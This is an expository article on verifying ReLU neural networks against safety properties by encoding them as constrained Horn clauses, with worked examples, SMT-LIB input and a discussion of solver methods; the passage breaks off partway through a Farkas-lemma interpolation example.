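# Constrained Horn clauses for verifying neural networks against safety properties

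## Neural networks, safety properties and constrained Horn clauses

A constrained Horn clause is a logical implication that joins arithmetic conditions with predicates whose meaning is unknown. Program verifiers, which prove that software cannot reach an error, translate programs into sets of these clauses and pass them to a solver. The solver may find a meaning for every unknown predicate, which proves the program correct, or it may find a chain of implications that ends in an error. A trained neural network is also a program, a fixed series of multiplications, additions and comparisons, so these clauses can express the claim that a network never gives a dangerous output for a certain range of inputs.

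Clauses can encode either a network's exact arithmetic or if-then rules extracted from the network as an approximation. A proof from the exact encoding holds for the network, but a proof from the extracted rules holds only for the rules, which may disagree with the network on some inputs.

### ReLU networks

A feed-forward neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. Given an input vector x, the layer computes f(Ax + b). The map from x to Ax + b is affine, which means that each entry of the result is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Training fixes the weights and biases. The trained network applies its layers in order, with no loops and no memory of earlier inputs.

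In a ReLU network, the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which acts on each number separately. The output layer usually omits it. Each ReLU and the sum z that feeds it form one neuron. When z is positive, the neuron is active and outputs z; when z is negative, it is inactive and outputs 0. At z = 0, both cases give 0. A neuron's *phase* is whether it is active or inactive.

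Bollig gives a network with two inputs and three neurons that computes the larger of its inputs:

```
output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)
```

For the inputs 3 and 5, the three sums are −2, 5 and −5, so only the middle neuron is active and the output is 5. If the inputs are swapped, the sums become 2, 3 and −3, so the first two neurons are active and the output is 2 + 3 = 5 again. The whole formula simplifies to x₂ with the phases of the first run and to x₁ with those of the second. Any ReLU network likewise becomes a single affine function once the phase of every neuron is fixed, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases.

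Changing the weights of the same three neurons can make the network much harder to interpret. Bollig's second example returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to compute the maximum with a small error, but three samples are not enough to show how large the error can get.

### Safety properties

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats full correctness as unrealistic for neural networks because nobody can write down a formula for, for example, what makes a picture show a cat. He turns to narrower properties, including safety, which requires that a program never get into a bad state. For a feed-forward network, a *safety property* consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition that the outputs must meet for every input satisfying the precondition. There are usually infinitely many such inputs.

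A much-used example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 networks from an early prototype of the system. Each network receives the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It computes a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

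One property concerns a head-on encounter. Its precondition is that the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft moving at 960 feet per second or more. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, which means that the system must not advise the drone to hold its course. Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because their inputs vary continuously and an error can lie between the tested values.

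A network that violates a property is not necessarily dangerous. Another of the ACAS Xu properties required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Each property also concerns only a single evaluation of a network. Checking whether a sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart requires analysing a loop, because each advisory changes the next input.

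### SMT solvers and linear real arithmetic

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, meaning values for its variables that make it true. A background theory fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and ≤. For ReLU networks, the relevant theory is *linear real arithmetic*. Its variables range over the real numbers, and its terms are sums of rational constants and rational multiples of variables. Its formulas are built from comparisons between terms, using logical connectives and quantifiers.

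The constraint 2x − 0.5y ≤ 3 belongs to linear real arithmetic, but x·y ≤ 3 does not, because it multiplies two variables. ReLU can be expressed in the theory because it splits into two linear cases: y = max(0, z) holds exactly when either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. The sigmoid, another common activation function, cannot be expressed because it contains an exponential. An algorithm can decide every formula of linear real arithmetic, and Bollig uses this fact to show that verifying ReLU networks is decidable for any property the theory can express.

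An SMT solver can verify a safety property by searching for a counterexample. It checks whether a conjunction of three conditions is satisfiable, namely that the inputs x meet the precondition, the outputs y are what the network computes from x, and y violates the postcondition. For example, one property of Bollig's inaccurate maximum to check is that, for inputs between 0 and 100, the output is never below the larger input. The inputs 4 and 93 satisfy the formula and refute the property, because the output, 92.79, is less than 93. If no assignment satisfied the formula, the property would hold for every input in the range.

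### Constrained Horn clauses

The unknowns in such a query are numbers. In a set of *constrained Horn clauses* the unknowns are predicates. Each clause has the form

```
H ← φ ∧ p₁(t₁) ∧ … ∧ pₙ(tₙ)
```

and reads from right to left: if everything on the right holds, then so does H. The right-hand side is the *body*. In it, φ is a constraint, a formula of a background theory such as linear real arithmetic, and each pᵢ(tᵢ) applies an unknown predicate to some terms. The left-hand side is the *head*, which is either one application of an unknown predicate or the constant false. The implication must hold for all values of its variables.

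Weiser, Esen and Rümmer (2026), in *Symbolic Execution of Constrained Horn Clauses*, distinguish three kinds of clause: facts, whose body is only a constraint; rules, which derive one predicate from others; and goals, also called *query clauses*, whose head is false. Since false never holds, a query clause can be true only if its body is impossible, so a query clause whose body describes a bad state forbids that state.

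Liang, Rümmer and Brockschmidt (2022), in *Exploring Representation of Horn Clauses using GNNs*, illustrate the translation with a short program over the integers:

```
assume(x == n && y == n && n >= 0);
while (x != 0) {
    x = x - 1;
    y = y - 1;
}
assert(y == 0);
```

Both variables start at n, the loop counts them down together until x reaches 0, and the assertion is that y is then also 0. Three clauses encode the program. The unknown predicate L(x, y, n) represents the values the variables can have each time control reaches the top of the loop.

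```
L(x, y, n)          ← n ≥ 0 ∧ x = n ∧ y = n          (entry)
L(x − 1, y − 1, n)  ← L(x, y, n) ∧ x ≠ 0             (step)
false               ← L(x, y, n) ∧ x = 0 ∧ y ≠ 0     (assertion)
```

A *solution*, or model, assigns a formula to each unknown predicate so that every clause is true. For L, the formula x = n ∧ y = n satisfies the entry clause but not the step clause, because x is n − 1 after one pass. The formula x ≥ 0 satisfies both, but it allows x = 0 and y = 7, so the assertion clause fails. The formula x = y satisfies all three clauses, because the variables start equal, subtracting 1 from both keeps them equal, and y must therefore be 0 when x is 0.

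These are the checks in a standard proof by loop invariant. The formula holds on entry, each pass through the loop preserves it, and together with the exit condition it implies the assertion. A solution for L is therefore a loop invariant strong enough to prove this program correct for every n.

The invariant x = y also admits values that the program never reaches, such as x = y = −4. This is harmless because a solution only has to include all reachable values and exclude the bad ones. A loose solution can even be necessary. *Program Verification as Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Bjørner, McMillan and Rybalchenko, 2012) gives the example of a recursive function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, with the claim that the sum s is at least n. For positive n the exact relation is s = n(n + 1)/2, which is quadratic, so linear arithmetic cannot express it. The paper's solution, s ≥ 0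 ∧ s ≥ n, is linear and is enough to prove the claim.

When the property fails, there is a *derivation*, a finite chain or tree of clause applications that ends in false. Suppose the loop above subtracted 2 from y by mistake. With n = 1, the entry clause yields L(1, 1, 1), the altered step clause yields L(0, −1, 1), and the assertion clause yields false. No formula for L can make all three clauses true, and the derivation records a failing run on the input n = 1.

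A clause is *linear* if its body contains at most one unknown predicate, and nonlinear otherwise. This sense of "linear" is unrelated to linear arithmetic. All three clauses of the loop are linear. Derivations from linear clauses are chains, while those from nonlinear clauses can branch into trees. Weiser and colleagues explain that nonlinear clauses arise from function calls, because the body needs one predicate for the called function and another for the rest of the program.

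Clauses are *recursive* if some predicate depends on itself, either directly, as L does in the step clause, or through other predicates. Without recursion, one can replace each predicate with the bodies that define it until none is left, which gives a finite formula for an SMT solver. With recursion, this unfolding never ends, and the solver has to find an invariant. The clauses for a feed-forward network need no recursion because the network contains no loop, but those for a controller that calls a network repeatedly do need it.

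Recursion makes constrained Horn clauses harder to solve. De Angelis, Fioravanti and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis and Transformation of Constrained Horn Clauses for Program Verification*, note that satisfiability is undecidable in general, so a solver may answer "unknown" or never stop. They add that a set of clauses can be satisfiable even if no formulas in the chosen theory define its predicates in a way that satisfies the clauses. The property is then true, but a solver that looks for such formulas cannot prove it.

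### Why program verification adopted the format

Program verification needed intermediate formulas long before constrained Horn clauses. To prove that two statements in sequence lead from a condition P to a condition R, one needs a condition Q that holds between them, and for a loop one needs an invariant. Usually a user wrote these formulas and a tool checked them. Bjørner and colleagues observed that the proof obligations for loops, procedure calls, concurrent processes and some type systems all take the form of Horn clauses when unknown predicates replace the missing formulas. A solver, rather than the user, then has to find the formulas.

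They wanted software model checking, the automatic search for such proofs, to benefit from a shared input format and a growing stock of shared benchmarks, which had helped SMT solvers improve quickly. With clauses as the common format, a front end handles the programming language and generates the clauses, while the solver works on pure logic. Someone with a new solving algorithm can try it out without writing a C parser, and can compare it with other algorithms on identical problems. Gurfinkel (2026), in *Constrained Horn Clauses for Program Verification and Synthesis*, describes this as separating proof methodology from proof search and considers it a key advantage. The clauses can grow large, however, because each predicate must take every variable in scope as an argument, which Bjørner and colleagues found to be the main source of bloat.

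De Angelis and colleagues point out that constrained Horn clauses have the same syntax and semantics as programs in constraint logic programming, an older field whose users run them as programs. Verification researchers added a set of interchangeable solvers. Weiser and colleagues list Eldarica, Golem, LoAT and Spacer, which is part of the SMT solver Z3. An annual competition runs solvers on public benchmarks, and *CHC-COMP 2023* (2024) covers its sixth edition. *Theta as a Horn Solver* (2025) describes one entrant, a general model checker whose developers adapted its software-verification techniques to clauses.

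### Two opposite meanings of "satisfiable"

An SMT query for a counterexample is satisfiable if some inputs violate the property, whereas a set of Horn clauses is satisfiable if there are predicates that rule out every violation. A result of "satisfiable" therefore means that the property fails in the first case and holds in the second.

| Solver's answer | SMT query for a counterexample | Constrained Horn clauses |
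|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | The property fails, and the assignment is a counterexample | The property holds, and a solution proves it |
| Unsatisfiable | The property holds | The property fails, and a derivation yields a counterexample |

For the head-on encounter, Katz and colleagues obtained "unsatisfiable" on all 42 networks they tested, meaning the property holds for each. An exact translation of the same problems into Horn clauses would be satisfiable. Tools can depart from the convention for clauses. Bjørner and colleagues describe a query command in Z3 that counts a query as satisfiable when a derivation exists, so "satisfiable" there means the bad state is reachable.

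## Encoding a ReLU network and its property exactly as Horn clauses

The exact encoding follows the network layer by layer. One unknown predicate represents the values that a layer can produce, and one clause links each layer to the next. A network with two inputs and two neurons is large enough to show every step:

```
h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y  = h₁ + h₂
```

When x₁ is the larger input, only the neuron for h₁ is active and y = x₁ − x₂. When x₂ is larger, only the neuron for h₂ is active and y = x₂ − x₁. The network therefore computes |x₁ − x₂|, the distance between its inputs. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the distance is at most 1, so the property y ≤ 1 holds. The stricter property y ≤ 0.5 fails, for example at the inputs 1 and 0.

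### From layers to clauses

Four clauses encode the network, the precondition that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the postcondition y ≤ 1:

```
P₀(x₁, x₂) ← 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1                               (input)
P₁(h₁, h₂) ← P₀(x₁, x₂) ∧ relu(x₁ − x₂, h₁) ∧ relu(x₂ − x₁, h₂)     (hidden layer)
P₂(y)      ← P₁(h₁, h₂) ∧ y = h₁ + h₂                               (output layer)
false      ← P₂(y) ∧ y > 1                                          (query)
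```

Here relu(z, h) stands for the two linear cases of ReLU, (z ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ h = z). Only P₀, P₁ and P₂ are unknown. The input clause puts every permitted input into P₀. The hidden-layer clause puts a pair (h₁, h₂) into P₁ whenever some pair in P₀ produces it, and the output-layer clause puts y into P₂ whenever some pair in P₁ produces it. The query clause contains the negated postcondition, so it is true only if P₂ contains no value above 1.

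In this form, a network with k layers needs k + 2 clauses: one for the precondition, one for each layer and one for the postcondition. It also needs k + 1 predicates, and each layer's predicate has one argument per neuron. Albarghouthi writes each ReLU as two implications, (z > 0 ⇒ h = z) ∧ (z ≤ 0 ⇒ h = 0), which is equivalent to the disjunction. He shows that such constraints capture the network's behaviour exactly, and that the size of the formula grows linearly with the number of nodes and edges in the network.

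Some postconditions need several query clauses. Proving 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 requires excluding both y < 0 and y > 1, and each case can have its own clause. The head-on property for ACAS Xu needs only one clause, because it is violated when the score for "clear of conflict" is at most each of the other four scores, and a single conjunction of inequalities expresses this condition.

The encoding is exact for arithmetic on real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point, fixed-point or integer arithmetic, which rounds results. SMT solvers can model this arithmetic bit by bit, but Albarghouthi notes that doing so takes more computation in practice, so most encodings use the reals. A proof from the four clauses therefore holds for the network computed in real arithmetic, but does not rule out that rounding could push an output past the limit.

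### A solution for y ≤ 1 and a derivation against y ≤ 0.5

The following formulas solve the clauses:

```
P₀(x₁, x₂):  0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
P₁(h₁, h₂):  h₁ ≥ 0 ∧ h₂ ≥ 0 ∧ h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1
P₂(y):       y ≤ 1
```

Only the hidden-layer clause takes some thought. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0. At most one of x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ is positive, so at most one of h₁ and h₂ is nonzero. The inputs differ by at most 1, so neither output exceeds 1, and therefore h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.

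The formula for P₁ must relate the two neurons to each other. The separate bounds 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 1 are correct, but they also admit h₁ = h₂ = 1. The output-layer clause would then put y = 2 into P₂, making the query clause false, so the best bound these intervals can prove is y ≤ 2. The intervals can't be tightened, because h₁ reaches 1 on the input (1, 0) and h₂ reaches 1 on (0, 1). Any pair of intervals that covers both cases also admits the impossible pair (1, 1).

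Other formulas for P₁ would also work. The layer produces only pairs in which one value is 0 and the other lies between 0 and 1. These pairs form two line segments that meet at the origin of the (h₁, h₂) plane. The postcondition allows every pair with h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, so any formula that includes both segments and stays within that limit solves the clauses. The formula above describes the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the smallest convex shape containing the segments.

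For the property y ≤ 0.5, the query clause's condition becomes y > 0.5, and the clauses have no solution. The input clause yields P₀(1, 0). On these inputs the two sums are 1 and −1, so the hidden-layer clause yields P₁(1, 0). The output-layer clause then yields P₂(1), and the query clause yields false because 1 > 0.5. The derivation starts with the counterexample, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and its later steps give the value of every neuron on that input.

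### The clauses as solver input

Solvers read clauses in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. CHC-COMP, the annual solver competition, publishes a restricted version of the language for Horn clauses. In that format, the problem for y ≤ 1 is:

```
(set-logic HORN)

(declare-fun P0 (Real Real) Bool)
(declare-fun P1 (Real Real) Bool)
(declare-fun P2 (Real) Bool)

; input
(assert (forall ((x1 Real) (x2 Real))
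  (=> (and (<= 0.0 x1) (<= x1 1.0) (<= 0.0 x2) (<= x2 1.0))
      (P0 x1 x2))))

; hidden layer
(assert (forall ((x1 Real) (x2 Real) (h1 Real) (h2 Real))
  (=> (and (P0 x1 x2)
           (or (and (<= (- x1 x2) 0.0) (= h1 0.0))
               (and (>  (- x1 x2) 0.0) (= h1 (- x1 x2))))
           (or (and (<= (- x2 x1) 0.0) (= h2 0.0))
               (and (>  (- x2 x1) 0.0) (= h2 (- x2 x1)))))
      (P1 h1 h2))))

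; output layer
(assert (forall ((h1 Real) (h2 Real) (y Real))
  (=> (and (P1 h1 h2) (= y (+ h1 h2)))
      (P2 y))))

; query
(assert (forall ((y Real))
  (=> (and (P2 y) (> y 1.0))
      false)))

(check-sat)
```

Operators come before their arguments, and the body of each clause comes before its head. The three declarations introduce the unknown predicates as functions from real numbers to true or false. The correct answer for this file is "sat", and adding the command `(get-model)` makes a solver print the formulas it found. Replacing 1.0 with 0.5 in the query changes the correct answer to "unsat".

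In this format, the head of a clause may apply a predicate only to distinct variables, so the output-layer clause introduces y and sets it equal to h₁ + h₂ instead of using the shorter P₂(h₁ + h₂). Besides the unknown predicates, the body can also contain any SMT-LIB formula over the clause's variables, including the disjunctions for the ReLUs. The competition's formatting script merges several query clauses into one, so a postcondition with many parts also fits the format.

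Network clauses use real numbers, but all six competition tracks in *CHC-COMP 2023* used integer arithmetic, alone or with arrays or data types. The organisers had dropped the tracks for linear real arithmetic, which accepted only clauses of a restricted shape, because for two years nobody had entered a solver that needed the restriction. The 2023 rankings are therefore weak evidence of how well the same solvers would handle a neural network.

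### Which values a predicate has to carry

The predicates in the example have few arguments because each layer of a feed-forward network uses only the previous layer's values. *The Relationship between Craig Interpolation and Recursion-Free Horn Clauses* (Rümmer, Hojjat and Kuncak, 2013) gives a general rule for chains of constraints, in which the predicate at any point takes the variables that occur both before and after that point. The constraints after the hidden layer contain h₁ and h₂ but not x₁ or x₂, so P₁ doesn't need the inputs as arguments.

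This changes when the postcondition compares outputs with inputs, as in the claim y ≥ x₁ − x₂. The query clause now mentions the inputs, so every predicate has to pass them along:

```
P₁(x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂) ← P₀(x₁, x₂) ∧ relu(x₁ − x₂, h₁) ∧ relu(x₂ − x₁, h₂)
P₂(x₁, x₂, y)      ← P₁(x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂) ∧ y = h₁ + h₂
false              ← P₂(x₁, x₂, y) ∧ y < x₁ − x₂
```

The formula h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂ ∧ h₂ ≥ 0 works for P₁, and y ≥ x₁ − x₂ works for P₂. Two extra arguments add little overhead, but a network that takes an image as input would need one extra argument per pixel in every predicate.

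Properties that compare two runs of a network also enlarge the predicates. One example is global robustness, which requires that any two sufficiently similar inputs receive the same class. A network with a decision boundary cannot meet this requirement for all continuous inputs, because two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore apply it only when the network classifies at least one of the two inputs with high confidence. They turn the comparison into an ordinary safety property by self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side. In clause form, each layer predicate would take the values of both copies. The predicate for a layer of 50 neurons would then have 100 arguments, and its formula could limit how much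 the two copies' values differ at that layer.

### Three ways to write the ReLUs

The hidden-layer clause above encodes both phases of each neuron in one constraint. This *disjunctive* encoding has one clause per layer, regardless of the layer's width. One can also split the cases into separate clauses, so that every constraint is a conjunction of linear equations and inequalities.

The *neuron-by-neuron* encoding first computes all the sums in a layer and then applies one ReLU at a time. Each neuron has two clauses, one for each phase:

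```
Q₀(z₁, z₂) ← P₀(x₁, x₂) ∧ z₁ = x₁ − x₂ ∧ z₂ = x₂ − x₁
Q₁(h₁, z₂) ← Q₀(z₁, z₂) ∧ z₁ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0
Q₁(h₁, z₂) ← Q₀(z₁, z₂) ∧ z₁ > 0 ∧ h₁ = z₁
P₁(h₁, h₂) ← Q₁(h₁, z₂) ∧ z₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₂ = 0
P₁(h₁, h₂) ← Q₁(h₁, z₂) ∧ z₂ > 0 ∧ h₂ = z₂
```

Q₁ represents the state halfway through the layer, when one neuron has its output and the other still has only its sum. The solver must also find formulas for these intermediate predicates. Here, −1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1 ∧ z₁ + z₂ = 0 works for Q₀, and 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1 ∧ h₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 works for Q₁, with the triangle for P₁ as before.

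The *phase-pattern* encoding has no intermediate predicates. It has one clause for every combination of phases in the layer:

```
P₁(h₁, h₂) ← P₀(x₁, x₂) ∧ x₁ − x₂ > 0 ∧ x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = x₁ − x₂ ∧ h₂ = 0
P₁(h₁, h₂) ← P₀(x₁, x₂) ∧ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ x₂ − x₁ > 0 ∧ h₁ = 0 ∧ h₂ = x₂ − x₁
P₁(h₁, h₂) ← P₀(x₁, x₂) ∧ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0 ∧ h₂ = 0
P₁(h₁, h₂) ← P₀(x₁, x₂) ∧ x₁ − x₂ > 0 ∧ x₂ − x₁ > 0 ∧ h₁ = x₁ − x₂ ∧ h₂ = x₂ − x₁
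```

One can delete the last of these clauses because its constraint requires x₁ and x₂ each to be larger than the other, which is impossible.

The three encodings grow very differently with the width n of a layer:

| Encoding | Clauses per layer | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 50 | Predicate arguments per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | n |
| Neuron by neuron | 2n + 1 | 5 | 21 | 101 | n(n + 1) |
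| Phase pattern | 2ⁿ | 4 | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | n |

For a layer of 50 neurons, the neuron-by-neuron encoding has 51 predicates with 2,550 arguments in total, while the disjunctive encoding has one predicate with 50 arguments. But the disjunctive encoding's single clause is large. Its constraint contains 2,500 weights and 50 disjunctions if the previous layer also has 50 neurons. The neuron-by-neuron encoding has the same weights, all in the clause for Q₀, while the phase-pattern encoding repeats weights across clauses.

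Deleting impossible phase patterns helps mainly in layers near an input with few dimensions. If a layer has 50 neurons and two inputs, a line separates the two phases of each neuron. The 50 lines divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions, so at most that many phase patterns can occur. With 50 inputs, all 2⁵⁰ patterns are possible.

The layer predicates also let the clauses list each layer's phase patterns separately. Two layers of 10 neurons need 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 phase-pattern clauses, while the full network has up to 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of phases. A derivation picks one pattern in each layer, and a solution has to rule out every combination that would derive false.

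All three encodings permit the same formulas for the layer predicates, so the choice of encoding affects the solver's work but not the meaning of the problem. Rümmer and colleagues point out that one can merge two clauses with the same predicates, C ∧ p → q and D ∧ p → q, into the single clause (C ∨ D) ∧ p → q. Merging all the phase-pattern clauses of a layer gives a clause equivalent to the disjunctive one. Substituting the definitions of Q₀ and Q₁ into the neuron-by-neuron clauses has the same result.

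### Satisfiable exactly when no counterexample exists

Let N be a network with layers f₁, …, fₖ, and let Pre and Post be the precondition and postcondition. A counterexample is an input x for which Pre(x) is true and Post(N(x)) is false. The clauses are satisfiable exactly when no counterexample exists.

Suppose the clauses have a solution, and take any x that meets the precondition. The input clause makes P₀(x) true. The clause for layer 1 then makes P₁(f₁(x)) true, the clause for layer 2 makes P₂(f₂(f₁(x))) true, and so on up to Pₖ(N(x)). If Post(N(x)) were false, the body of the query clause would be true and the clause would be false. But a solution makes every clause true, so Post(N(x)) is true and x is not a counterexample.

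Conversely, suppose no counterexample exists. Let P₀ be true for exactly the inputs that meet the precondition, and let each later Pᵢ be true for exactly the values that layer i produces on those inputs. This choice makes the input clause and the layer clauses true. Every y in Pₖ equals N(x) for some x that meets the precondition, so Post(y) is true. The body of the query clause therefore cannot be satisfied, so every clause is true.

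The converse depends on the layer constraints being exact. If they admitted outputs that the network never produces, the clauses could be unsatisfiable even though the property holds. For the other direction, the constraints only have to include every output that the network does produce, because a solution then rules out all counterexamples.

### Unfolding gives back the SMT query

Since the clauses contain no recursion, repeated substitution eliminates every predicate, starting from the body of the query clause:

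```
P₂(y) ∧ y > 1

P₁(h₁, h₂) ∧ y = h₁ + h₂ ∧ y > 1

P₀(x₁, x₂) ∧ relu(x₁ − x₂, h₁) ∧ relu(x₂ − x₁, h₂)
           ∧ y = h₁ + h₂ ∧ y > 1

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 ∧ relu(x₁ − x₂, h₁) ∧ relu(x₂ − x₁, h₂)
           ∧ y = h₁ + h₂ ∧ y > 1
```

The last formula is the standard SMT query for a counterexample. Bollig builds the same formula directly, joining consecutive layers with existential quantifiers over the values passed between them.

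For a feed-forward network, Horn clauses add no expressive power, because a single SMT query can check any property that the clauses can. To prove the property, an SMT solver only has to establish that the query is unsatisfiable, while a clause solver has to produce a formula for every layer.

Rümmer and colleagues describe these formulas in terms of interpolation. If two constraints A and B contradict each other, an *interpolant* is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and mentions only variables that A and B share. Solving a chain of clauses amounts to finding a sequence of interpolants for a contradictory conjunction. Each formula must follow from the one before it together with the next part of the conjunction, and the last formula is false. In the example, the parts are the precondition, the hidden layer, the output layer and the negated postcondition. The sequence is the square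 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, the triangle, the bound y ≤ 1, and false.

The problem is decidable because unfolding the clauses produces a formula in linear real arithmetic, but finding a counterexample is NP-complete in general.

The size of the unfolded formula depends on the ReLU encoding. In the disjunctive encoding, each predicate occurs in only one body and has only one defining clause, so the formula is about as long as the clauses themselves. In the neuron-by-neuron encoding, each predicate after Q₀ has two defining clauses, both containing the previous predicate. Plain substitution therefore doubles the formula at every neuron and produces 2ⁿ cases for a layer of n neurons. Rümmer, Hojjat and Kuncak (2013) identify repeated use of a predicate in clause bodies as the source of this growth in *Disjunctive Interpolants for Horn-Clause Verification (Extended Technical Report)*. Their solver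 expands such problems lazily and stops once the expanded part is contradictory.

The form of the clauses also affects worst-case complexity. One could treat ReLU as a procedure with its own unknown predicate R(z, h), defined once for the whole network by two clauses. Each layer clause would then contain one application of R per neuron and would no longer be linear in the Horn-clause sense. Over the integers, Rümmer and colleagues show that general recursion-free clauses are far harder to solve in the worst case than linear ones. R would not by itself cause that difficulty, because a ReLU has only two cases, but the layer encoding avoids nonlinear clauses entirely.

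### Why the solution can always be a formula

The proof that the clauses are satisfiable interprets each predicate as a set of values, but a solver has to return a formula. For recursive clauses, suitable sets can exist without suitable formulas. This cannot happen for a feed-forward ReLU network, because the values a layer produces always form a finite union of polyhedra. A polyhedron is the set of points satisfying finitely many linear inequalities, which may be strict here.

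The argument proceeds one layer at a time. A precondition in linear real arithmetic describes a finite union of polyhedra. Each phase pattern of the next layer adds one linear inequality per neuron, so the points of a given polyhedron that produce the pattern also form a polyhedron. The layer is affine on these points, so it maps them to another polyhedron. A layer of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so its outputs again form a finite union of polyhedra.

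In the example, the pattern in which only the neuron for h₁ is active produces the points with 0 < h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ = 0. The opposite pattern produces the matching points with h₁ = 0, and the pattern with both neurons inactive produces the origin. Together they give an exact formula for the hidden layer:

```
(h₂ = 0 ∧ 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1) ∨ (h₁ = 0 ∧ 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 1)
```

Rümmer and colleagues prove a more general theorem about finite sets of clauses without recursion. It requires a constraint language in which every contradictory pair of constraints A and B has an interpolant. Linear real arithmetic meets this condition, because eliminating from A the variables that do not occur in B gives an interpolant. The theorem shows that three statements are then equivalent: the clauses can be solved by sets, they can be solved by formulas, and the unfolded query is unsatisfiable.

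Neither argument shows that a short formula exists. The number of polyhedra can grow by a factor of 2ⁿ at each layer of n neurons, so an exact description of a late layer in a wide network may be much too long to write down. In practice a solver needs a looser formula, like the triangle, that leaves out most of this detail but still excludes every bad output, and the existence proof gives no method for finding one.

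### Activation functions outside linear arithmetic

The encoding works for any layer that linear real arithmetic can describe. This includes all activation functions made of finitely many linear pieces separated by linear conditions, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of outputting 0. It also includes max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. Albarghouthi's general encoding uses one implication for each linear piece. Convolutional layers need no separate encoding, because Bollig describes them as ordinary layers in which many weights are 0 and some neurons share their weights.

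The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, cannot be expressed in linear arithmetic. With either function, the clauses still have a solution exactly when there is no counterexample, provided predicates may be arbitrary sets, because that proof uses no special feature of ReLU. The argument with polyhedra fails, however, and so does the guarantee of an algorithm. Bollig shows that verifying networks with ReLU, a logarithmic variant of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh is equivalent to deciding formulas over the real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentiation. Alfred Tarski asked whether any algorithm can decide such formulas, and Bollig lists the question as open. Albarghouthi states more broadly that arithmetic with functions such as exp, cos and log is undecidable. That is correct when cosine is included, but it does not settle the case of the exponential alone.

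One can still use linear clauses for a sigmoid by replacing the curve with a region that contains it. Albarghouthi divides the input range at −1, 0 and 1 and, for each interval, allows every output the sigmoid could take on that interval. For an input between 0 and 1, the constraint permits any output between 0.5 and 0.73. A solution of these clauses proves the property for the real network, since the region contains the whole curve. A derivation may give a false counterexample, because it can combine the input 0.5 with the output 0.73, although the sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62. One therefore has to run the network on the proposed counterexample to check whether the violation is real. More dividing points make the region narrower and false counterexamples rarer, but add more cases per neuron.

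Softmax, which many classifiers use to turn their final scores into probabilities, also contains exponentials. It never changes the order of the scores, so one can omit it when the property concerns only which class has the highest score. Athavale and colleagues could not omit it, because their version of robustness depends on the network's confidence. They extended Marabou, a ReLU verifier, with a linear over-approximation of softmax and proved bounds on the resulting error.

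## How a Horn clause solver proves or refutes the property

For the network that computes |x₁ − x₂|, a solver has to find a formula for each layer, such as the triangle for the hidden layer, or show that no such formulas exist. Solvers use two main families of algorithm. Abstraction refinement, used by Eldarica, starts with coarse descriptions of the predicates and refines them each time they allow a derivation that cannot really happen. Property-directed reachability, used by Spacer, starts from the bad outputs and works back towards the inputs, excluding one region of values after another. Both methods get their formulas from interpolants.

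### Computing an interpolant

Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, explains how to compute interpolants in linear real arithmetic using Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply each inequality by a non-negative number and add the results so that every variable cancels, leaving a false statement such as 0 ≤ −2. To get an interpolant for two contradictory constraints A and B, one uses the same multipliers but adds only the inequalities from A. Variables that occur only in A cancel within this partial sum, because B has no terms that could cancel them. Strict inequalities need a related theorem by Motzkin.

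Suppose that only the neuron for h₁ is active. For the output to exceed 1, all of these lines would have to hold:

```
1 − x₁ ≥ 0            (input)
x₂ ≥ 0                (input)
x₁ − x₂ − h₁ = 0      (hidden layer)
−h₂ = 0               (hidden layer)
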